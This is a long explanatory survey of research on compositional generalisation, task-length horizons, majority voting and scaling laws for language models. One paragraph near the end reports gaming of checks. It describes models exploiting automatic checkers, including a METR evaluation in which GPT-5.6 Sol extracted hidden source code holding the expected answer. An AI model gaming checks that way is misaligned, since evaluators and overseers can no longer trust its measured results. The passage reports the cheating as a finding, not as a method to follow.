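A model can thus handle problems several times larger with no added parameters, but the method failed in three ways. First, it worked badly when the model was poor at the individual parts. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, whereas one that started at 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

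Another cause was a faulty rule for joining answers. To add 1160 and 2245, the rule splits the numbers into blocks, gets 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, and writes 33105 instead of 3405. Training on such answers helped at first, then made the model worse. Removing every problem with a carry between blocks fixed this, and the model could still solve such problems.

Filtering did not help when one kind of correct solution was missing. The string task is to find the length of the longest run of one symbol. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule uses the longer of the two original runs, which gives four. Removing such wrong answers still left the model with no correct example of a run longer than those in the parts. Accuracy was close to zero when the joined run was three symbols longer than either original, even though overall accuracy was high.

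The same weakness appeared in a more realistic task, in which a 2-billion-parameter model wrote chains of two to six text-processing commands. The model had learned every command individually. Its accuracy was 88% when all the commands in a chain had appeared in combinations during training, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had.

Even flawed combined solutions can be a useful starting point for reinforcement learning. On chains of five text operations, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, so it received no reward to learn from. A model first trained briefly on combined solutions, only 77% of which were correct, improved steadily with reinforcement learning.

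Software around a model can also split a problem and join the results each time the model answers. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested a system that keeps a long text outside the model's context window. The model writes code to divide the text and send pieces to fresh copies of itself, so each copy receives an input of familiar size. After training on short tasks, the system did nearly as well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the system improved less. The number of parameters stayed fixed. But when the model must read every piece separately, longer texts require more calls to the model and so more inference compute.

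### The number of combinations and the hardest one

GPT-4's results on Skill-Mix show that the number of skill combinations a model covers can be a poor measure of the difficulty it can handle. The benchmark's 101 skills form 5,050 pairs and 1.27 billion sets of six. GPT-4's success rate was 94% on pairs and 29% on sets of six, so it could handle about 4,700 pairs and 370 million sets of six. The number of combinations it covered rose 77,000-fold while its success rate fell by more than two thirds.

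A model can also cover more combinations without handling more complex ones. Adding 100 similar skills to the list would multiply the number of possible sets of five by 33, but each task would still ask for five skills in four sentences. A model that learned the new skills as well as the old ones would cover 33 times as many combinations but be no better at combining six skills. That is a large gain for someone who wants a model to answer many varied requests, but it is worth much less to someone who wants a proof of one hard theorem, which may need dozens of ideas in the right order.

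Problems with the same number of parts can still differ in difficulty. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The expressions (a + b) × (c + d) and a + (b × (c − d)) both use three operations, but the first splits into two independent halves, while the second nests the operations one inside another. The models mastered shallow, balanced expressions first and deep, unbalanced ones later. Among expressions of equal depth, they still had trouble with those nested mostly on the right.

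## How small gains in reliability lengthen the tasks a model completes

One wrong step can ruin a long task. A model that gets 99% of steps right has only an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row without a mistake. By the same arithmetic, a small rise in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and cannot recover from a mistake. It then completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a success threshold s and taking logarithms gives the longest task it can complete that reliably:

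H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% threshold | Steps at an 80% threshold | Steps at a 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, −ln(p) almost equals the error rate, 1 − p, so at the 50% threshold H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles H. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.1% adds 8 steps to H, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds 347.

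*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. If H starts at one step and doubles each period, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains shrink from 21 percentage points to 2 while the task length grows 32-fold. Whether progress seems to be levelling off or growing exponentially depends on the measure, as it does with Elo ratings and playing strength.

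### From error rates to capacity

If the error rate per step falls as a power of capacity, H, the length of task a model can complete, grows as the same power. In the scaling law behind Arora and Goyal's theory, multiplying both parameters and training data by ten roughly halves the excess loss on the next token. That loss is a different measure from the error rate on a step of work, but if step errors fell at the same pace, doubling H would take ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and therefore a hundred times the training compute.

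On that assumption, a developer who increased parameters and data tenfold every year would double H every year and multiply it by 1,024 in ten years. If the developer instead increased both each year by the amount used for the first model, they would be 11 times as large after ten years, and H would only about double. With a power law, task length grows exponentially over time only if parameters and data do.

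Task length H would grow exponentially with capacity itself only if each equal addition of capacity cut the error rate by the same factor. Loss follows a power law, which falls much more slowly.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues measured how long models can carry out a simple procedure. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its value, added it to a running total and stated the new total. Because the prompt supplied the facts and the plan, the test isolated the model's ability to carry out the steps.

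Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning. Every model except the two smallest was almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The researchers saw no sign of diminishing gains. With at most four sizes per family, they did not fit a scaling law, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the number of correct turns grows with model size as a power law or faster.

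Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger networks may have the advantage because they contain several internal circuits for the same calculation, whose errors partly cancel. Greater knowledge cannot explain the advantage, since the task requires none.

Even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on, which violates the formula's assumption that it stays constant.

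To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the context caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Adding parameters reduced the problem with long contexts but did not stop errors from leading to more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors.

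Removing older turns from the context helped, but this works only when the model needs just the latest total. Asking models to check their earlier work had mixed results, partly because the checks introduced mistakes and used up the context window. The effect disappeared in Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before each answer. This could be because developers train the mode by reinforcement learning, or because the software removes the reasoning from previous turns.

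Thinking also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Words added in one turn | Error rate per word implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
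| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. GPT-5 completed lists five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet, although by the formula their accuracies per word differ by only about 0.04 percentage points. These gains required more inference compute because the models wrote many more tokens before answering. In principle a network could add the whole list in parallel, so the researchers repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is probably harder to do in parallel. Models again needed written reasoning to get beyond the first steps.

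### Task horizons in 2026

The step counts come from models released in 2025, and real work rarely divides into equal steps. The evaluation group METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The group usually runs a model six times on each task, then fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the time a skilled person takes. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It measures difficulty, and a model often finishes a task of that length several times faster than a person would.

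GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR, gives horizons of about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

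The individual figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people 8 hours or more, and the group later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, so its figures may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

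The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when the calculation accounted for failed human attempts.

However, the same proportional increase in human time adds more difficulty for a model at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with data from 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If every minute of human work carried the same risk of error,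 a 30-minute task would be much harder than a 3-minute one.

METR's results conflict with a constant error rate in another way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt independently had a roughly 50% chance of success, six successes or six failures in a row would be rare. Success therefore depended much more on the task than on chance errors in a given attempt.

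The gap between thresholds fits this explanation. Under the formula, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report that put the two at about 12 hours and 1.5 hours, a ratio of 8. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but one would expect a ratio this large if models reliably fail on some fairly short tasks.

These figures therefore need care when the goal is 99% reliability. For a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, the constant-error formula would give a horizon of about 10 minutes at 99%, while an S-shaped curve through the two figures in the May report would give under a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%.

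None of this establishes that the horizon grows exponentially with capacity. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, and a power law with an exponent of about 1.4 would connect the two rates. But part of the gain came from better algorithms. The exponent is close to 1 if we instead use effective compute, which Fogelson and colleagues assume grows 11-fold a year for the richer developer.

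Horizons on real work may be far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the 80% horizons predicted from models' benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on work inside the companies. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measurement and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

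If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach an 80% threshold at any length, so bad requests can greatly affect the result. But METR gives reasons to expect a real gap. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

### Voting on every step

A developer can also make each step more reliable without changing the model. Suppose several copies answer each step separately, and software accepts the majority answer. If each copy errs independently on 1% of steps, three copies produce a wrong majority only when at least two err together:

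3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

By the horizon formula, the system then has an even chance of completing about 2,300 steps, up from 69. A majority of five gives about 70,000 steps, and a majority of seven about 2 million. Each additional pair of votes multiplies the number of steps by roughly 30.

Task length grows exponentially with the number of votes per step. The number of parameters stays the same, so the extra capacity is inference compute, or hardware if copies of the model run at the same time. Every step still has to run, so the total work does not shrink. The 2-million-step task needs 14 million answers, so task length grows slightly more slowly than total compute.

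The benefit depends heavily on how accurate each copy is. With many votes V and an error rate e below one half, the majority's error rate falls roughly as

(4e × (1 − e))^(V/2).

When each vote's error rate e is 1%, adding two votes cuts the combined error rate by a factor of about 25, and somewhat more when there are only a few votes. When e is 40%, adding two votes cuts the combined error rate by only about 4%, so halving it takes about 34 extra votes. If every copy is more likely than not to give the same wrong answer, adding votes makes the result worse.

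Voting also works best on small pieces. A copy with 99% accuracy per step gets a 10-step piece entirely right 90% of the time, but a 100-step piece only 37% of the time. If the copies that make mistakes all give the same wrong answer, a vote on whole 100-step pieces would usually select that answer.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Researchers have used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, to test models on long tasks. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

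Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to pairs of models. One model in each pair wrote out long reasoning before answering. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but worse on medium-sized ones. On larger puzzles the accuracy of both collapsed to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues took as evidence of a fundamental limitation that reasoning only postponed.

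Sinha and colleagues disagree with that interpretation. The models followed the correct procedure for many moves before going wrong, so they evidently had the right plan but failed to carry it out. The formula shows that such a failure can look sudden. With a constant accuracy of 99% per move, a model would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. Its success rate would be 53% with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and practically zero with ten. The decline comes entirely from the length of the puzzle, since ten disks take 33 times as many moves as five.

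*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, raised other objections. The automatic scoring did not distinguish between a model failing to reason and a model reaching its limit on how much it can write. Some of the puzzles in the study had no solution. The comment also pointed out that the length of a solution is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a short program can produce every move in the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks.

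Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, answered with MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 dependent moves, without a mistake. MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for every move, and each call returns the move and the new position. A call receives only the information it needs for its move, not a long history, so earlier errors cannot accumulate in its context.

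For each move, MAKER keeps requesting answers until one leads every other by k votes. If a copy is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the correct answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At p = 0.99, raising k by one makes a wrong choice about 99 times less likely. A lead of three votes would give only a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves, while a lead of four would give 98.9% and need about 4.1 answers per move. For 40 disks, or about 1.1 trillion moves, a lead of seven would give nearly the same chance. The number of answers per move would less than double, but the total would rise nearly two-million-fold.

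The system also throws out answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting. Meyerson and colleagues reasoned that a model that gets the format wrong may have made other mistakes, and that those mistakes are more likely to recur across copies. They found that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were enough.

Their result shows that a collapse on longer puzzles need not come from a limit on the underlying model. But the researchers defined the steps in advance, so the result does not show that the model could have divided up an unfamiliar problem. They treat how to find good divisions automatically as an open question. Many of the tasks METR has in mind are also harder to divide. In debugging a complex system, for example, one repair may reveal a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

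### When copies make the same mistake

The voting calculations assume that copies make errors independently. Copies of one model have the same parameters and training, so when one gets a step wrong, the others may too. The next table keeps each copy's error rate at 1%, but its last column assumes that a tenth of those errors occur on steps that every copy gets wrong.

| Votes per step | Steps at a 50% threshold, all errors independent | Steps at a 50% threshold, one tenth of errors shared |
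|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 560 |
| 5 | 70,000 | 690 |
| 7 | 2,000,000 | 693 |

Adding more votes cannot raise the last column above 693, because shared errors alone occur in 0.1% of steps. The exponential relation holds only until shared errors become the main cause of failure. After that, longer tasks require a better model or a different kind of check.

Sinha and colleagues tried voting on the running total with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3. They took several answers per turn and chose the majority answer, using as many tokens in total as the model would have spent on written reasoning. Voting helped only slightly, much less than written reasoning did, and the model still did not match a larger one that answered directly. One version of the test gave the model two words per turn, which none of the models could handle without reasoning, so there was often no correct majority.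 The result gives reason to doubt that many small models can replace a large one, although they note that voting works much better in mathematics.

METR's data suggest a similar limit on whole tasks. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so voting among those attempts would not have solved any of them.

An automatic checker can catch mistakes that every copy makes. If a program fails its tests, the model can try again, so a single error no longer ruins the task. But models sometimes exploit the checker instead of solving the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. According to Metavert, METR's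 reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Some work has no automatic checker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Combining more of the models' answers would help only if good answers were common enough to win the vote, or if someone could pick out a good one.

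## What measurements show about model size, prediction and problem size

Voting and checking can make a model more reliable, but the error rate before these steps depends on the model. Researchers have measured how errors fall with model size mainly through loss, the error in predicting the next token. They have much less often directly measured the largest problem that a model of each size can solve.

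### The cost of halving the loss

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with N parameters and ample training text reaches a loss of about

(8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.

A language model's loss falls as a power of its number of parameters, not counting the table that converts tokens into numbers. The exponent is 0.076, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many parameters. For a large model trained on limited text, the exponent for the amount of text is 0.095, so halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much text.

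The Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted two years later and Arora and Goyal used in their theory, has the form

E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can remove. The fitted values are 1.69 for E (Arora and Goyal use 1.61) and 0.34 for α. Only the second term depends on the number of parameters, and halving it takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters.

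Later fits changed α much less than the other constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published graph, then refitted the formula. The parameter exponent α rose from 0.339 to 0.348, the data exponent β rose from 0.285 to 0.366, and E rose to 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, and rounding the published constants had made the fit worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used a different collection of web text and found an exponent of 0.353, assuming that α and β are equal. Across these fits, halving the parameter term requires 7.1 to 7.7 times as many parameters.

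The figures 7.7 and 9,000 differ largely because the two formulas halve different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no E, so it treats the whole loss as reducible. The table applies Besiroglu and colleagues' constants to models with unlimited data.

| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total loss when parameters double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 0.54 | 2.36 | 4.9% |
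| 7 billion | 0.18 | 2.00 | 1.9% |
| 70 billion | 0.08 | 1.90 | 0.9% |

Doubling the parameters removes 21% of the reducible loss in every row. At 300 million parameters, this lowers the total loss by about 5%, the same rate that Kaplan and colleagues found with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In larger models the reducible part is a smaller share of the total, so each doubling lowers the total by a smaller percentage. A formula without E predicts a 5% fall per doubling at every size, which would eventually bring the loss toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten before then but saw no sign of it in their experiments.

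*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) examines a related gap in the exponents for training compute. Kaplan and colleagues had reported 0.057, while the Chinchilla formula gives 0.155 or 0.178, depending on whose constants one uses. Pearce and Song used that formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the size range Kaplan and colleagues had studied. When they left the token table out of the parameter count and fitted a curve without E, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan's.

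The token table matters because it takes up much of a small network. Pearce and Song estimate that it holds half of all parameters when the rest of the network has about 10 million. Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested that the two studies recommended different model sizes because of their training schedules. Pearce and Song tested this by training five small models and found that the schedule mattered far less than how parameters were counted.

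The 7.7-fold figure also holds only if data is not the bottleneck. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives a reducible loss of 0.157. Limited data accounts for 0.075 of this, which extra parameters cannot remove. Halving the reducible loss with the same data would therefore take more than 10,000 times the parameters. Increasing both parameters and data about sevenfold would also halve it, but would take roughly 49 times the training compute.

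Predictions far beyond the fitted range are less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to lower-compute training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, then predicted runs with other ratios. The Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation on average, compared with 50% for Kaplan and colleagues' formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines elements of both formulas, and in one test its error on the runs furthest from the fitted ones was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's.

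Better training methods can also lower the loss at every model size, and METR has calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen unusually fast since early 2026. But for a fixed method, each halving of the reducible loss still requires multiplying the number of parameters.

### A long tail of rare skills

One explanation for the power law is that predicting text requires a huge number of separate skills, a few constantly and most very rarely. In their quantization model, Michaud and colleagues treat a network's abilities as indivisible units, called quanta, which the network learns in order from most to least often useful.

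Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A model with room for only the n most common skills fails whenever another skill is needed, which happens with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n^a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the error rate is therefore roughly proportional to 1/N^a, where N is the model's parameter count.

When a is 0.34, the most common skill accounts for 28% of all occasions and the thousandth for about one in 37,000. A model with the thousand most common skills still fails about 8% of the time. Cutting that to 4% takes about 7,700 skills, or 7.7 times as many, which is the same ratio as in the Chinchilla formula. The next thousand skills help much less than the first thousand because they come up much less often.

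If each skill were instead half as common as the one before it, each added skill would halve the remaining error. Under the constant-error formula for long tasks, this would double the length of task the model could complete. Exponential growth is therefore possible if rare situations become negligible quickly enough, but the loss curves show no sign that language works this way.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives a similar result for the number of training examples. In the simplest case, a learner meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it appears. If K situations are equally common, the share still unmastered after D examples falls exponentially, as about e^(−D/K). If their frequencies follow the power law above, the share falls only as D^(−a/(1 + a)). Novikov notes that researchers had already found this formula in studies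 of debugging, assembly and repair work. He concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur and only secondarily on how the learner works.

The two exponents allow a rough check of the theory. If a is 0.34, the exponent for data should be 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues' original value of 0.285 is fairly close to that, but the refitted value of 0.366 is not. The simplest version of the theory therefore fits the corrected estimate poorly, although text and skills may be related in more complicated ways than it assumes.

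A power law in the loss is weak evidence for this theory, because Novikov lists several other mechanisms that produce the same shape. For example, a network may learn some patterns in its data much faster than others, or the exponent may depend on how many independent ways the data can vary. His model also treats each situation as either mastered or not, and it leaves out generalisation. A network that has learned to carry digits in addition, for instance, needs no separate skill for each rare sum.

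### Problem size measured directly

A low loss does not establish how long a sum a model can add. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of limit in five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these models by distillation, training smaller existing models to imitate the 671-billion-parameter R1.

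The researchers used four tasks whose size, n, they could control. In the addition task, the model had to add n whole numbers between 0 and 100. In the brackets task, it had to decide whether a string of n brackets, of three kinds, was properly nested. For parity, it had to decide whether a string of n binary digits contained an even number of 1s, and for index, it had to find the number at a given position in a list of n. The researchers used 12 sizes from 2 to 500, with 100 random problems at each. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the reasoning had not finished after 75,000 tokens.

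For each model, the success rate fell roughly exponentially with problem size until it reached a floor. Laber and colleagues summarised the speed of the fall by a characteristic size, ν. If a model always solves the smallest problems and the floor is zero, its success rate is

e^(−n/ν).

This is almost the same as the constant-error formula for long tasks, with an error rate of one per ν items. The problem size a model can handle is 0.69 × ν at a 50% threshold and 0.05 × ν at 95%. A stricter threshold lowers this size but doesn't change its scaling exponent.

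On addition, the characteristic size rose from 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. A power law with an exponent of 0.69 fitted the five models well, so doubling the parameters multiplied the characteristic size by about 1.61. The table gives the results for all four tasks, with the randomness of the models' answers at the recommended setting.

| | Addition | Index | Parity | Brackets |
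|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic size, 1.5 billion parameters | 26 | 75 | 25 | 27 |
| 7 billion | 67 | 202 | 81 | 42 |
| 14 billion | 131 | 615 | 57 | 39 |
| 32 billion | 212 | 287 | 42 | 45 |
| 70 billion | 364 | 679 | 103 | 34 |
| Scaling exponent | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 95% interval | 0.53 to 0.85 | 0.19 to 0.86 | −0.07 to 0.57 | −0.17 to 0.30 |
| Effect of doubling parameters on size | × 1.61 | × 1.43 | × 1.19 | × 1.05 |

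The exponents for parity and brackets depend heavily on the statistical method. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing succeeds half the time. On long bracket problems, the larger models levelled off near 50%, while the smaller ones often gave no answer and scored close to zero. A method that assumes accuracy levels off at the same floor for every model gives an exponent of 0.69 for both tasks. The table uses a method that lets the floor vary, because it predicted held-out results much better on these two tasks. On addition and index, the shared-floor method predicted better. When the floor can vary, the intervals for the parity and brackets exponents include zero, so the data do not establish that larger models can handle larger problems of these kinds.

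The addition results are the clearest, and they rule out exponential growth within this family. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, an increase of 5.5 billion, multiplied the characteristic size by 2.5. If every further 5.5 billion had done the same, the 70-billion-parameter model would have had a characteristic size of about 3 million numbers instead of 364. Growth was also slower than linear, because 47 times the parameters gave only 14 times the size.

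On the index task, doubling the length of the list made correct answers 43–48% longer, but model size had no clear effect on their length. The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 47 times as many operations per token as the smallest model, so each answer takes far more inference compute, although the larger model is more likely to be right at a given problem size.

Laber and colleagues suggest two reasons for the slow growth. The first is that solving a larger problem may depend on the network's depth or width, which both grow more slowly than its total number of parameters. For comparison, adding about five layers doubled the length that networks could handle on the A5 task without written steps. The second is that large problems may require several abilities at once, such as applying a method to longer inputs and writing a longer solution than any in the training data. The ability that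 improves most slowly would set the limit.

A theory of how much information a transformer must pass across its input does not explain the differences between tasks. Size mattered most for addition and least for brackets, yet Laber and colleagues conjecture that both are hard under this theory. Earlier proofs show that parity and index are easy under it.

Five models from one distilled family are a narrow basis for a general law. Four started as Qwen models and the largest as a Llama model, which splits text into tokens differently, so the models differ in more than parameter count. The index results are especially uneven, and the 14-billion-parameter model did far better than the 32-billion one. The two largest characteristic sizes on that task also exceed the length of the longest lists in the experiment. All five models were trained to imitate the same teacher, and models trained separately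 at each size could scale differently.

Accuracy on logic puzzles shows a similar decline with problem size. *ZebraLogic* (Lin et al., 2025) tests models on puzzles whose clues determine who lives in each house and what their other attributes are. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements, which is 216 for a three-by-three puzzle and about 1.4 × 10^17 for a six-by-six one. Accuracy fell sharply as the number of arrangements grew, and neither larger models nor more inference compute removed the decline.

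Those results come from models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so they are a poor guide to what models can solve in late 2026. They also don't establish a fixed limit on reasoning, because small errors at each deduction could cause the same kind of collapse as in the Tower of Hanoi.

### The estimate of 10^26 parameters

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how large a model would have to be to work on its own. Their test, the Survival Game, counts how many wrong attempts a system makes before it finds the right answer. Questions it gets right on the first attempt add nothing to the count, so the result depends mainly on how many wrong attempts it makes on the rest.

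The classification depends on how quickly long runs of failure become rare. Suppose the probability of exactly x failures is proportional to 1/x^r for large x. If the decay rate r is at most 2, the average number of failures is infinite, and the system is at the "Limited" level. If r is between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. A system at this "Capable" level usually succeeds after a reasonable number of failures but is too unpredictable to run unsupervised. Above 3, both are finite, and Zhan and colleagues call the system "Autonomous". No real list of possible answers is infinite, so they treat a failure count as infinite when it approaches the number of attempts needed to try every possibility.

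For language, the researchers gave each model a passage written by a person and had it rank every possible next word, rather than letting it make repeated attempts at a whole task. They counted one failure for each word the model ranked above the one the person had written. If the person's word came 21st, the model had 20 failures.

They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and estimated r from failure counts between 10 and 100, where a power law fitted very well. They then plotted r against model size on logarithmic scales, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to r = 3.

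| Kind of text | Parameters at which the line reaches the Autonomous level |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, law, code | About 10^18 |
| Factual questions, patents, academic and medical papers | About 10^21 |
| General web text | About 10^26 |

Zhan and colleagues calculated that storing 10^26 parameters would take 5 × 10^15 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They estimated that models would take 70 years to reach that size, starting from a trillion parameters and assuming that the affordable size doubles every 18 months. For mathematics, law and code, their estimate was about 30 years.

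This forecast depends mostly on extending the straight line far beyond the data. The largest model in the experiment had 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the estimate for general text is 1.4 × 10^15 times the size of the largest. If the line still passed through the same point at 72 billion parameters, a 10% steeper slope would lower the estimate by a factor of 24, and a 10% shallower slope would raise it by a factor of nearly 50.

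Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models fell below the line on many tasks. They still assume a straight line, which they call optimistic, because better training methods might bring large models back up to it. If the downward bend continued, even 10^26 parameters would not be enough.

However, the test may not measure what a system needs to work independently. A sentence can often continue in several good ways, so choosing a different word from the author's need not be a mistake. To handle this, Zhan and colleagues assume that the number of failures before reaching one particular answer is proportional to the number before reaching any acceptable answer, but they say they have not verified this. Similarly, the term E in the Chinchilla formula accounts for the part of any text that is unpredictable at any model size. A very capable system could fail to reach r = 3 just because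 people's choice of words is hard to guess.

The test also prevents models from working out an answer before giving it. On school arithmetic, models had to produce the final number immediately, and the researchers concluded that they "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction". The same models did better on competition mathematics, where they had to predict a worked solution one word at a time. Laber and colleagues allowed written reasoning, and their 32-billion-parameter model, built from a Qwen model, had a characteristic size of 212 numbers on addition. This suggests that the poor arithmetic results came largely from the test's format.

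Zhan and colleagues' results also suggest that factors other than size can raise r. In recognising handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier reached the Limited level and a basic neural network the Capable level. A convolutional network, which is designed around the structure of images, came close to the Autonomous level. Newer language models also tended to do better than older ones. A forecast based only on parameters leaves out such improvements.

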